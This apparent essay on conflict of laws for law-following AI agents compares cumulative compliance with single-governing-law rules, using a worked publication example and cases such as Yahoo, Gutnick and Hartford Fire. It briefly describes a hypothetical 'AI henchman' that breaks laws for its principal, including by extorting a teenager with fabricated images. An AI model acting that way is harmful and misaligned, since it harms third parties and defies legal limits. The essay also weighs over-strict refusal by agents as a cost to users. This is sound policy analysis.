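# Which country's law should an AI agent obey: every applicable law or a single governing law?

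## Whose law an AI agent should obey

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks on a computer for someone, such as searching the web, sending messages, buying things and publishing pages. Countries regulate many of these acts differently. A person acting online faces the same problem, but is usually in one country and knows its rules at least roughly. An agent may run on servers in one country, for a company in a second and a user in a third, and affect somebody in a fourth. If its designers want it to obey the law, they have to decide which law or laws it should follow.

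Conflict of laws, also called private international law, is an old legal field for disputes involving several legal systems. Writers on AI agents have come to it only recently, through the more basic proposal that agents should obey the law.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of that proposal. It argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the principal (whoever the agent acts for) wants them. Such an agent still works loyally for its principal's benefit and follows lawful instructions, but it refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

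They contrast this with what they call an AI henchman, which treats the law purely as a source of risk to its principal. A henchman may break few laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but it will break one when the benefit to its principal outweighs the risk. One of their examples is an agent that spots a 16-year-old boasting about his cryptocurrency gains in a chat group, fabricates sexual images of him and extorts most of the money.

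O'Keefe and colleagues care most that an agent obeys central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and they do not insist that it obey every law. They would let it run some legal risk. They think the case for making agents obey the law is strongest where agents do the work of government officials. They want the agent to read the law in ordinary language and reason about it, rather than have programmers translate statutes into code. The agent would consult a lawyer when the question is hard.

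A developer could give an AI agent a set of ethical values to follow instead of the law, and developers already do some of this. O'Keefe and colleagues object that AI developers are a very narrow group of people to be choosing values for everyone else. They point to the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini image generator, which drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and convinced many critics that the company was building its own politics into the product. They argue that law has a better claim to obedience in a republic because elected representatives make it and independent judges check it. Law is also easier to work with because people broadly agree on where to find it, legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims, and courts can settle disputes about what a rule means, while ethics has no equivalent of a court.

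This argument is good within one country but loses some of its force across borders. A California statute has democratic legitimacy for Californians but none in particular for someone in Munich, and a monarchy's decree lacks it even at home. No court sits above all national courts to decide whose law prevails, so the advantage of having an authority to settle disputes is also partly lost.

### The question nobody put on the agenda

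O'Keefe and colleagues close with ten research questions, none of them about which country's law an agent should obey. One is about which laws an agent should have to follow, but they mean which kinds of law, since it matters more that an agent avoids murder than that it avoids jaywalking.

Foreign law barely appears in the rest of the article either. In a footnote to the examples, the authors assume, for ease of analysis, that everything in them falls under United States jurisdiction. They say that people can violate international law from a computer, and that a henchman could work across jurisdictional lines to cover its tracks. They also quote a draft European code of practice that listed "lawlessness" among the dangerous tendencies a developer should look for in a model.

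They come closest to this question when they discuss how an agent should decide whether an act is illegal. One option is to predict how a court would rule. American federal judges do something similar when they apply state law and have to predict what the state's highest court would say. Unlike those judges, however, an agent may not know whose law is at issue.

No legal system clearly places duties on AI agents today, so it is not obvious how an agent could break the law. A follow-up essay, *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025), compares two options. Courts could treat an agent's act as illegal whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, or legislatures could place actual duties on agents. O'Keefe prefers actual duties, mainly because agents will do things no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Both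 options leave open which country's law applies, because courts would have to choose a country's law for the hypothetical human, and actual duties would have to come from a particular legislature, or from several that disagree.

The AI companies' own published rules also largely leave open which country's law a model should obey. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, required models to "comply with applicable laws" and barred them from producing illegal content or taking illegal actions. By October of that year, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. If that aim favors any country's law, it favors the law of countries that can enforce their laws against OpenAI.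 The company also promised ChatGPT's users more openness when it changes a model's behavior significantly because of "local laws", but didn't specify whose location determines which laws are local.

Anthropic's first constitution for its model Claude, from 2023, steered the model away from responses associated with "illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". It also borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in AI design, points out that the 2026 constitution dropped the borrowed texts. The 2026 constitution makes the rule of law one of many things for Claude to weigh, and counts following relevant laws among the habits of a good professional. These documents rely on the words "applicable" and "relevant", which don't specify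 which country's law to follow.

### One report, four laws

This section uses one case to compare the proposed rules. A California company deploys an agent, making it available for others to use. A French citizen living in Dubai asks the agent to publish a report on a man in Germany. The report includes the man's criminal conviction from 20 years ago. The conviction is genuine, the details come from the public record of his trial, and he finished serving his sentence long ago.

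In California the man would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over publication of the conviction. The US Supreme Court held in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) that the First Amendment protects accurate publication of facts from public court records. The California Supreme Court applied the principle in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004), when it rejected a privacy claim by a man who had served his sentence years before a television program reported his conviction.

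The user could face prosecution in the United Arab Emirates, where the federal cybercrime law of 2021 makes it an offense to publish information about a person online with intent to harm that person, even if the information is true. The user's liability therefore depends largely on why they want the report, which the agent may not know.

French law is somewhere in between. It used to bar defamation defendants from proving the truth of facts more than ten years old, or of convictions the law had since wiped from the record. The Constitutional Council struck down the first bar in 2011 and the second in 2013, so truth is now a defense in both cases. The man could still try suing under privacy law or the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions but allows exceptions for journalism.

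Germany is the hardest place to defend the report. German courts weigh the man's right of personality against the publisher's freedom of expression, and they give his right more weight as the years pass. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court stopped a television film that would have named an accomplice to a notorious killing shortly before his release. In 2019 it held that the magazine *Der Spiegel* might have to keep old reports of a 1982 murder conviction from turning up in searches for the convicted man's name. There is no fixed cutoff, and the GDPR applies here too. A new report that names a private person after 20 years, with no fresh reason to do so, would probably be unlawful.

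Kolt and colleagues ask whose law an agent should follow in a case like this, and they list possible answers: the law of the place where the agent operates, of the place where its servers are located, of the developer, the deployer or the user, or of the people its actions affect. They also ask who gets to decide, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. They don't choose an answer to either question. They suggest that designers should work from established principles of conflict of laws, with help from technical aids such as location data.

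Some of these options look weak when applied. "Where the agent operates" means little for a web page that anyone can open. The server's location is a worse guide, because a cloud company can move a job from Oregon to Ireland overnight to save money, and it would be strange if the German man's rights changed as a result. The developer's home also seems a poor guide when another company turned the developer's model into a product. That leaves the deployer, the user and the person affected, and the serious proposals rely mostly on these three. Kolt and colleagues list the user's location but not nationality, so their list excludes French law in the example, although France may well take an interest in what its citizens do abroad.

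They make a bigger assumption when they frame the choice as determining "the relevant jurisdiction", in the singular, and then applying its rules. Their options do not include obeying every country's law at once, although that is the most natural reading of an instruction to comply with applicable laws.

### Making law, choosing law, enforcing law

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "jurisdiction", which people use for several different powers.

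International lawyers call a state's power to make law for an act prescriptive jurisdiction. States claim it over acts on their territory, over their own citizens abroad, and often over acts abroad that have effects at home. These claims can overlap. California, the UAE, France and Germany could each find some ground for regulating this report, and Germany's claim would not cancel the UAE's.

A court chooses a governing law, usually in a private dispute. If the man sues for damages, the court has to decide which country's rules determine whether he wins, and it may apply foreign law. Courts do this routinely for contracts and accidents, but not for crimes. A judge in Dubai who hears a prosecution under the cybercrime law applies UAE law, without considering whether California's would fit the case better. So even if it is settled which law governs the man's claim, the user can still be prosecuted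 at home.

A state also has the power to enforce its law by arresting people, seizing property or blocking a website, but this power mostly stops at the border. Police in Dubai can arrest the user, but German police cannot. If the man wins damages in Germany and the company has no assets there, he will need help from an American court, which may well refuse.

A law-following agent is supposed to obey the law even where disobedience has no consequences, so enforcement should not settle which states it obeys. Businesses often consider only the states that can actually punish somebody, which may be sensible for them, but an agent that did the same would have the attitude of a henchman. If the agent looks instead to every state with power to make law for the act, it gets a very long list. It needs something like a choice-of-law rule, but one that also covers criminal law and regulation, where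 courts do not offer a choice.

A court also chooses a law at a different time from the agent. By then the harm has occurred in an identifiable place and somebody has sued, and the court starts from its own country's choice-of-law rules. The agent must choose before acting, when no harm has occurred and it does not know whether or where the man will sue. Since countries have different choice-of-law rules, the same report can have one governing law if he sues in Germany and another if he sues in California. Telling the agent to predict what a court would decide therefore does not help much unless the court is specified.

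A judge has to rule on the report as published, but the agent can leave out the conviction, remove the name, ask the user what the report is for, or decline the job. Sometimes little is lost by such caution, though a user with a legitimate reason to publish may disagree. Publishing first and correcting later is a poor substitute for caution, because other people will have copied the page.

### The candidate rules

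- Cumulative compliance: act only in ways that satisfy every applicable law at once, which people often shorten to "obey the strictest".
- The deployer's law: follow the law of the company's home, here California.
- The user's law: follow UAE law if residence counts, or French law if nationality does.
- The affected party's law: follow the law of the person who bears the effects, here Germany's.
- A baseline with exceptions: follow one governing law, but give way to rules that another state treats as overriding.
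- Uniform rules: follow standards that many countries share, through treaties or commercial practice, in place of any one country's law.
- No single rule: accept that the right law depends on the kind of act and the kind of legal question, and decide accordingly.

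## The 1990s argument over law on the internet

Lawyers argued over a similar problem when the web was new. A web page can have readers in every country as soon as it is published, and in the mid-1990s it was unclear which countries' laws its author had to obey. A few American law professors debated the question in journals, and judges in France and Australia soon had to decide it in cases involving companies.

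### Every law at once

Johnson and Post (1996), in *Law And Borders*, argued that the law had always relied on location in several ways that no longer worked on computer networks. A government had power over the people near it. What those people did mostly affected their neighbors, so a government that answered to the local population had a good claim to make the rules there. Borders also warned travelers that different rules applied on the other side, and Johnson and Post compared them to signposts. Someone who opens a web page gets no such warning and usually doesn't know where the server is.

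Johnson and Post relied most on an argument about effects. They argued that a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium or Belize that Brazilians can read. Minnesota's attorney general was then claiming power over gambling on foreign web pages because Minnesotans could open them. If access were enough to give Minnesota power over a site, it would also be enough for Singapore or Iraq, and every site would have to obey every territory's law at once. Johnson and Post thought this absurd. They concluded that no country should rule the network alone, since none had a better claim than the rest.

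Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place with its own law. They argued that people enter it knowingly, through a screen and usually a password, so it is fair to hold them to its rules. The people who run and use each part of the network would write those rules, and governments would defer to them much as they defer to churches, clubs and stock exchanges. Johnson and Post based this deference on comity, the practice by which one state gives weight to another's laws and judgments out of respect. Governments would stop deferring where online rules damaged the vital interests of people who never went online. Barlow (1996) made a political version of the argument in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, telling governments that they had neither a moral right to rule the network nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear".

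### Goldsmith's reply

*Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) uses the example of Digitalbook.com, an invented Seattle company that sells digital copies of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* to two anonymous customers. One lives in Singapore, which in the example bans the book as pornography, and the other lives in London, where someone else owns the copyright.

Goldsmith thought only the speed of the internet was new, since people had long used mail and telephone to harm people in other countries. By the middle of the twentieth century, lawyers had also given up the idea that each event has one proper governing law. A state may now regulate a foreign act if it has substantial effects at home. In the *Hartford Fire* case of 1993, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England. Goldsmith accepted that rulings like this affect other countries,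 but pointed out that a foreign site can also harm people in Germany, and he saw no reason why Germany should have to tolerate that harm.

People who deal with each other online can avoid some conflicts by choosing a law in their contract. This works only for rules that the law lets them change, which excludes criminal law and rules that protect outsiders, and the contract can't bind people who didn't sign it. Goldsmith used the same point against self-government online. A network's users can defame or defraud people who have never visited it, and he doubted that the network's own rules would make users pay for the damage. The German man whose old conviction an agent is about to publish is in a similar position, since he hasn't crossed an electronic border or agreed to anyone's rules. Johnson and Post's exception for vital interests doesn't really solve this problem, because somebody has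 to decide when those interests are at stake.

Goldsmith answered the remaining fear, of having to obey every country's laws at once, by pointing to the limits of enforcement. Tobago, he wrote, can pass a law that claims to bind the whole world, but the law's effective reach depends on Tobago's ability to enforce it. He wanted people to measure the threat by "a regulation's enforceable scope, not by its putative scope". A state needs other countries' help to enforce its laws beyond its borders. Foreign courts have no general duty to enforce its judgments and often refuse when a judgment goes against their own country's policies. Extradition treaties generally require that the act be a crime in both countries.

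Most people who post online have no presence or property in most countries, so in practice they can ignore those countries' laws. A company with offices abroad cannot ignore the laws of the countries where it has them, but it earns money there and is free to leave. Goldsmith admitted that a publisher might unexpectedly face penalties on later traveling to a country whose law the publication had broken. He considered the risk small, and said no country had yet punished anyone for effects they could not foresee in a place they did not know about.

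Goldsmith also expected technology to help. In December 1995 Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service, over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not yet block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. The skeptics cited this as proof that one country's law would end up governing everyone. Goldsmith pointed out that the company then gave German customers blocking software and began looking for a way to filter in Germany only. A newspaper publisher is liable wherever the paper circulates because the publisher controls where it goes, and Goldsmith thought websites would soon have the same control. Holding Digitalbook.com to Singapore's law seems much less unfair if it could cheaply keep the book out of Singapore than if it cannot tell who its customers are.

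### Post on scale

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, granted that a single online sale to Singapore is legally no harder to deal with than a bookshop's sale by mail. But he argued that a rule that works well when cross-border effects are rare can fail when almost everything has them.

He asked readers to imagine a world map with a light at the site of every event that has an effect in Singapore. In 1450, nearly all the lights would cluster around the island. In 1950, more lights would appear elsewhere, but a viewer could still tell roughly where Singapore was. On a map of online events in 2002, the lights would be scattered over the globe, and the viewer could not find the island.

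Post also had a precedent. In 1995 a critic of the Church of Scientology posted works by its founder to an online discussion group, and his service provider, Netcom, copied them automatically as it passed them on. Under American copyright law a copier could be liable without knowing about the infringement, so Netcom looked liable, as did every other server in the world that had carried the message. The judge decided that this result made no sense and held that Netcom had not directly infringed. Post thought it made just as little sense to hold every website to the laws of every country.

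Post's map overstates his case because it shows every effect, however slight. The rule Goldsmith defended requires substantial effects, and most web pages have none in Singapore. The Netcom case also gives little support to self-government online, since an ordinary court fixed the problem by adjusting an ordinary rule. Post's claim about scale is more convincing than the evidence he chose for it. *Law in the Digital Era* (2012) revisited the dispute with examples from copyright, privacy and free expression, and sided with Post on scale.

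Post also objected on grounds of consent. Goldsmith treated harmful local effects as enough to justify regulation, but Post believed that governments get their authority from the people they govern, and a bookseller in Seattle has no vote in Singapore. He argued that a legal system can tolerate some regulation without consent in marginal cases, but not as the norm.

### Yahoo in Paris

Two French groups, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. Displaying such objects is a crime in France. In May 2000 a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo replied that its servers and most of its customers were in the United States, that the First Amendment would prevent enforcement there, and that it had no technical way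 to comply.

The judge appointed three experts to examine the technical claim. The County Court of Paris reported their findings in its *Interim Court Order* (2000). About 70% of French users had internet addresses traceable to a provider in France. The estimate came from a trade association of French access providers, which could identify about 80% of connections as French and whose members served 87% of home users. Many of the exceptions were customers of large international providers such as AOL, whose French users appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought asking users whose location was in doubt to declare their nationality would raise the success rate to nearly 90%.

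The third was Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers. He accepted the 70% figure but objected to the declarations, because users could lie and many would resent the question. He also wondered why people around the world should have to answer it because of a French court order.

The judge was not persuaded, partly because Yahoo was already showing French visitors advertisements in French. He gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about 15,000 euros) a day. He added that Yahoo already banned cigarettes, live animals and human organs from its auctions, and that it would cost very little to ban Nazi symbols too.

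In January 2001 Yahoo banned them for customers everywhere, but denied that the French order was the reason. It also sued the French groups in California. A district court refused to uphold the order in November 2001, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2004 for lack of jurisdiction over the groups, according to case files kept by the EFF, a digital rights group that Barlow helped found. The litigation ended in 2006 without settling whether the order could be enforced in the United States.

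The facts support Goldsmith more than Johnson and Post. Even in 2000, websites could identify where most of their visitors were, and the tools have improved a great deal since. But Americans also lost access to auctions that were legal in America. If the French case contributed to this, it was the kind of spillover the skeptics had predicted, and it happened even though filtering was available.

### A Melbourne businessman and a server in New Jersey

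In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia dealt more directly with the choice between one law and many. *Barron's*, an American business magazine owned by Dow Jones, had published an article online that Joseph Gutnick said defamed him. He lived and worked mainly in the state of Victoria, and he sued there over alleged damage to his reputation in that state. Dow Jones argued that the law of New Jersey, where it kept its servers, should apply, because otherwise a publisher would have to take account of the law of every country on earth.

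Dow Jones allowed an exception for servers whose location was "adventitious or opportunistic", and the judges found that this made its simple rule much more complicated. They asked whether a company that puts its server somewhere cheap is being opportunistic, and what happens when it has servers in two countries. They agreed that publishers need to be able to predict which law will govern them, but wrote that "certainty does not necessarily mean singularity", meaning that a publisher can know in advance that several laws apply.

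The court dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the article was defamatory. Australian rules apply the law of the place where the wrong happened, and defamation ordinarily happens where people read the article and the victim has a reputation to lose. The judges thought it unrealistic to fear having to consider every country's law, because a publisher who knows whom an article is about can usually work out which defamation law that person would use. This reply is more useful to an agent than Goldsmith's because it does not depend on enforcement. It works for a report about one man in Germany, but helps less with an article that offends a religion or a government, because there is no one person whose home would indicate which law applies.

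In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Goldsmith and Tim Wu, another American law professor, concluded that the borderless internet had turned out to be an illusion. Governments had mostly enforced their rules by pressuring companies within their reach, and businesses had built borders of their own because customers in different countries wanted different things. Yahoo, which had resisted the French order on free speech grounds, had since agreed to help censor the internet in China. Goldsmith and Wu were judging who had the power to make rules, which was not the subject of Post's complaint about consent.

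### Ofcom and 4chan

A website with no staff or assets abroad can still ignore foreign regulation, as Goldsmith said it could. In March 2026 Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £520,000. According to City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'*, £450,000 of this was for failing to introduce age checks to keep children from seeing pornography. 4chan, which had not paid Ofcom's earlier fines, responded with a picture of a hamster.

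Hugo's *4chan Challenges Ofcom's Jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* describes how 4chan had also sued in federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom from enforcing the act against it in the United States. In the complaint, 4chan and its fellow plaintiff, the forum Kiwi Farms, maintain that they comply fully with American law, The Record reported.

Ofcom's demands are narrower than the ones Johnson and Post feared. The law firm RPC, in *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026), points out that the act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A site can comply by applying controls only to British visitors. If it refuses, Ofcom can ask a British court to order internet providers to block the site, the kind of indirect regulation Goldsmith described.

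Suppose 4chan had a law-following agent run its site. The agent could not dismiss the fine just because Ofcom has no way to collect it, since that is how a henchman reasons. It would have to ask whether Britain has legitimate authority to regulate an American site that British children can open. 4chan may have a good argument that it doesn't, but that argument is about legitimacy and would be just as good if the company had an office in London.

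### An agent that nobody has to force

Johnson and Post's claim that online acts affect every country equally was an exaggeration even for websites, and it is even less accurate for many AI agents. Booking a hotel in Lisbon or emailing a landlord in Osaka involves two or three countries, and the agent can usually tell which. Publishing to the whole web is a harder case, but Goldsmith's point about filtering applies well to it, since an agent can block a page for readers in Germany or leave a name out of the version they see.

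His confidence in choice of law carries over to private claims, such as a suit for damages. Choice of law helps less with crimes, because criminal courts apply only their own law. That rule is easy for courts to follow, but it doesn't help a person decide how to act when several states' criminal laws may apply.

The argument from limited enforcement does not carry over to an agent that obeys the law without being forced. Goldsmith conceded that many states can legitimately make law for the same act, but reassured his readers that few of them could enforce it. Weak enforcement does not reduce the number of laws such an agent follows. On Goldsmith's own account of international law, it may have to obey the state where it acts, the states its principal and deployer come from, and every state where the act has substantial effects. That is close to the result Johnson and Post called absurd. Post's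 point about scale also gets stronger, because one company's agents may carry out millions of tasks a day. A legislature could even write rules for foreign agents that it had no hope of punishing.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a foreign judgment because they think the foreign state has overreached, but they also refuse for other reasons. American courts generally will not collect another country's criminal fines or taxes, however reasonable these are, and since 2010 a federal statute has stopped them from enforcing most foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free speech standards. If a designer tried to keep part of the limit by having an agent treat such refusals as signs that a foreign law has no proper claim on it, an agent in California would end up following little besides American law. That rule may be defensible, but its designers would have to argue for it directly.

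The agent can still disregard most of what Tobago's imaginary law covers, because Tobago has no recognized connection to most of the world's acts. But requiring such a connection rules out fewer laws than one might hope. All four places connected with the report on the German man meet the requirement, including Germany, even though it might be unable to punish anybody for the report.

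## The case for obeying every applicable law

Under cumulative compliance, an agent would check the report on the German man against all four countries' laws and publish only what none of them forbids. There are good arguments for this rule, and large companies already follow something close to it, though Johnson and Post thought it absurd to hold a website to that many laws.

### Reasons to follow them all

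States seldom excuse someone for breaking their law on the ground that another state allows the act. A publisher that complies with California law can still break German law. Supporters of a single governing law therefore have to explain why an agent may break the other laws that apply to it, which is unnecessary if the agent obeys them all.

Some statutes make exceptions based on foreign law. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, allows a payment that the written law of the official's country permits. But an agent that relies on this exception is still obeying the American statute.

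The same act allows small payments that speed up routine official work, such as clearing goods through customs, but Britain's Bribery Act does not. Many multinational companies subject to both acts ban these payments everywhere, so they don't need to work out whether the United States or Britain has the better claim to regulate a payment in Jakarta.

Cumulative compliance also gives a deployer little reason to move to a country with lax laws. If the California company moved somewhere with no privacy law, its agent would still have to obey the laws of Germany, France and the UAE. The company would escape only the laws that applied because it was based in California, so moving would help only if those laws had forbidden something the others allowed.

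Finally, a designer can adopt the rule without ranking countries. O'Keefe and colleagues object to AI developers choosing values for everyone else, and a developer that decides which countries' laws count makes a similar choice. Cumulative compliance treats all legislatures alike, though it gives a dictator's decrees the same weight as a democracy's statutes.

### Two versions of the rule

Obeying every applicable law demands more than obeying the strictest one, though "obey the strictest" is common shorthand for it. Under the strictest-law rule, the agent follows whichever applicable law restricts an act most, on the assumption that this satisfies the others. Obeying every law also means carrying out any duties each law imposes.

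A company that follows only the strictest bribery prohibition can still break another country's bribery law. Britain's ban on small payments is stricter than the American rule, so the company would follow Britain's. But the American act also requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to keep accurate accounts, and a listed company that never paid a bribe could break that requirement through careless bookkeeping.

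Similarly, suppose the agent leaves the German man's conviction out of its report and publishes the rest with his name. This respects the strictest prohibition, but the GDPR generally requires anyone who collects personal data about someone from other sources to tell that person, unless an exception such as the one for journalism applies. An agent that looked only for prohibitions would miss this duty.

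The strictest-law rule is popular partly because an agent can always satisfy a prohibition by doing nothing. If laws contained only prohibitions, an agent could obey all of them by refusing any task that might break one. But laws also impose duties, so refusing may itself be illegal, and sometimes no available act satisfies every law.

### Hartford Fire

The closest legal test comes from the US Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the antitrust case that Goldsmith relied on. Nineteen states and many private plaintiffs accused insurance companies of conspiring to change the standard liability policy that businesses bought. The traditional policy covered incidents that happened while it was in force, even if the claim came much later. The defendants wanted to cover only claims made during the policy period and to stop covering sudden pollution.

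Some of the defendants were London reinsurers, companies that sell insurance to other insurers. An insurer that cannot buy reinsurance may be unable to sell a policy. The plaintiffs alleged that the London companies used this dependence to force American insurers to adopt the new terms, so that many California businesses could no longer buy the old coverage and almost none could get pollution coverage. The case reached the Supreme Court before trial, so the judges assumed the allegations were true.

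The reinsurers accepted that American antitrust law could in principle reach them, but asked the courts not to apply it, out of comity toward Britain. Parliament had set up a full regulatory system for the London reinsurance market, and the reinsurers' conduct was legal under it. The British government supported them. The appeals court agreed that applying American law would conflict significantly with English law and policy, but it thought the reinsurers' deliberate and substantial effect on American commerce outweighed the conflict.

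Justice Souter, writing for five of the nine justices, found no "true conflict" between the two countries' laws, because British law allowed what the reinsurers had done but did not require it. They could have obeyed both laws by not conspiring. He added that this holds even where the foreign state has a strong policy of encouraging the conduct. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, the ruling let courts dismiss antitrust cases on comity grounds only where foreign law required what American law prohibited.

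Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, called this a "breathtakingly broad proposition". He thought the Court should first have asked whether Congress meant the antitrust law to cover these people. American courts presume that Congress respects international law's limits on a state's power to regulate events abroad. In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), a Danish sailor sued a Danish shipowner under an American statute that covered "any seaman" injured at work. The Court decided that the statute did not apply, even though no foreign law had required the shipowner to do anything that American law forbade.

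Scalia took the limits from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law by a private body of lawyers. Under it, a state should not regulate an act connected with another state when doing so would be unreasonable. The factors include where the act takes place, who does it, how important regulating it is to each state, and how likely the two states' rules are to conflict.

Here the conduct happened mostly in Britain, the defendants were British, and Britain already regulated the market closely. The American interest looked slight, because Congress lets state insurance laws displace most federal antitrust law. Scalia also accused the majority of misreading the Restatement, under which the question of whether a person can obey both laws arises only after each country's claim to jurisdiction has been found reasonable.

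The majority's test matches cumulative compliance almost exactly, but it determines only whether two laws conflict. Scalia asked which laws apply at all. An agent could use both approaches by dropping any law with an unreasonable claim to the act and then obeying the rest. In the German example, France has the weakest claim because its only connection is the user's nationality. The report would still be ruled out without French law, because the man lives in Germany and the user is acting from Dubai.

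Reasonableness is hard to apply consistently. The appeals court had weighed similar factors in this case and decided to apply American law. Scalia found it unimaginable that anyone would call that result reasonable. His approach has had some success since. In *Empagran* (2004), a case about a worldwide vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court read the antitrust laws narrowly to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries. It held that foreign buyers could not sue in America over harm abroad that was independent of any harm in the United States.

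### Avocados

The Supreme Court had used a similar test in a domestic dispute thirty years before Hartford Fire. A California law banned the sale of avocados containing less than 8% oil, because immature fruit shrivels instead of ripening and shoppers can't easily spot it. Federal rules for Florida avocados based maturity on picking date, size and weight, not oil content. California rejected some Florida fruit that met the federal standard, and the growers sued.

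In the Supreme Court's *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), Justice Brennan wrote that federal law automatically displaces state law where obeying both is a "physical impossibility", as it would be if federal rules banned avocados with more than 7% oil while California banned those with less than 8%. But the Florida growers could satisfy the actual federal and California rules by leaving the fruit on the tree longer, because the federal certificate allowed them to sell earlier without requiring them to.

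After applying this test, which lawyers call dual compliance, the Court asked whether Congress had meant to displace state rules like California's, and found that it had not. It also ordered a new trial on whether California's law placed an unreasonable burden on trade between the states. So the growers' ability to obey both laws did not prove that California was entitled to make them do it. The US Constitution makes federal law prevail over state law when obeying both is impossible, but no constitution ranks German law against the UAE's, so a dispute between countries is harder to resolve.

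### Refusing a report that California protects

Under cumulative compliance, the agent refuses to publish the report on the German man in the form the user requested. German law probably forbids the report, and UAE law may forbid it too, depending on the user's motive. None of the four laws requires anyone to publish, so refusing breaks none of them, and there is no true conflict under the Hartford Fire test.

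California's strong protection for publishing court records does not change this result. The First Amendment gives people a right to publish without requiring them to, so staying silent does not violate it. But American courts protect these reports partly because the public has an interest in what happens in criminal trials, and cumulative compliance gives that interest no weight. Under this rule, a prohibition in one country always overrides a right in another, however important the right or trivial the prohibition. This is a serious drawback. Scalia made much the same complaint about the majority, which he said gave no weight to Britain's decision to allow the conduct.

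The agent can sometimes reduce what the user loses by offering to leave out the conviction. Blocking the page for readers in Germany might satisfy German law but not UAE law, since the user would still be publishing from Dubai. The agent would have to ask why the user wants the report and judge whether the answer is honest.

### Laws written with slack in them

Another objection is that lawmakers often do not expect people to obey their laws exactly. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, who observed that officials adopt broader rules than anyone expects to enforce in full, because such rules are easier to draft and administer. For example, a fixed speed limit is simpler than a rule against driving dangerously fast. It also applies to some safe drivers, but the police can use their judgment in enforcing it.

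An agent that obeys every rule exactly removes this slack. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a discussion at Cambridge in which scholars compared automatic compliance with perfect enforcement, a system that catches every violation. People often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. One of the report's examples is Zurich, which scrapped a traffic camera on one street after it produced millions in fines.

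The proceedings also discuss the GDPR, which authorities enforce selectively. Comprehensive automated monitoring could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. The proceedings cite Jakob Merane and Alexander Stremitzer's study of the Google Fonts case. In 2022 a Munich court awarded a man 100 euros because a website that loaded its fonts from Google had sent Google his IP address. Others then used software to find sites that did the same and sent their owners demands for payment in bulk.

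An agent's obedience is only partly like enforcement. A traffic camera leads to a fine for the driver, but an agent only declines to help, and the user can still publish the report without it. That freedom becomes less useful as people rely on agents for more of their work.

Obeying every applicable law makes the problem worse, because the agent gives up the leniency in every one of those legal systems at once. Each legislature may have written its rules broadly and counted on local officials to apply them sensibly. No legislature chose the combined result of applying all of those rules to the letter, which could be much stricter than any of them wanted.

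Exact obedience may also keep bad laws in place. *Law-Following AI* accepts that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI could obstruct reform and end civil disobedience against oppressive laws. Germany long had a rarely used law against insulting foreign heads of state. In 2016 the comedian Jan Böhmermann read an obscene poem about Turkey's president on television, and prosecutors investigated him under that law. The embarrassment led Germany to repeal it. An agent that obeyed the law exactly would probably have refused to publish the poem. The same caution could stop an agent from helping an exile criticize the government they fled, if that country's law applies to its citizens abroad.

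An agent could keep some leeway by reading each law as local officials normally apply it. This need not mean disregarding laws that can't be enforced. If police everywhere in a country ignore drivers who are slightly over the limit, that is some evidence of what the country expects of people. But Ofcom's inability to collect a fine from 4chan is not evidence of what Britain expects.

The more common reply is to limit the duty to serious laws. The Cambridge proceedings conclude that agents probably should not obey perfectly, at least for many laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues think that obeying every law may be too burdensome. Kolt and colleagues treat which areas of law to follow and which country's law to follow as separate design decisions. An agent could therefore follow the serious laws of every country with a proper connection to the act and ignore those countries' minor regulations.

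This reply works fairly well within one country, but countries disagree about which laws are serious. If only criminal law counts, the agent must obey the UAE's cybercrime law but can disregard most of the law protecting the German man, which is mainly civil. Adding basic tort law, as O'Keefe and colleagues would, may cover his claim, though an American lawyer might not consider that claim basic. The severity of the penalty is also a poor guide to how serious a law is, since some states punish insults to their rulers more harshly than fraud.

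The designer could instead count only what nearly every country treats as a serious crime, such as murder, fraud and extortion. The agent would then refuse to extort money from a teenager wherever it was working, as it would under almost any choice of law. It would still have no instructions about the conviction in the report, because the four countries disagree about it.

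## Why there is often no strictest law

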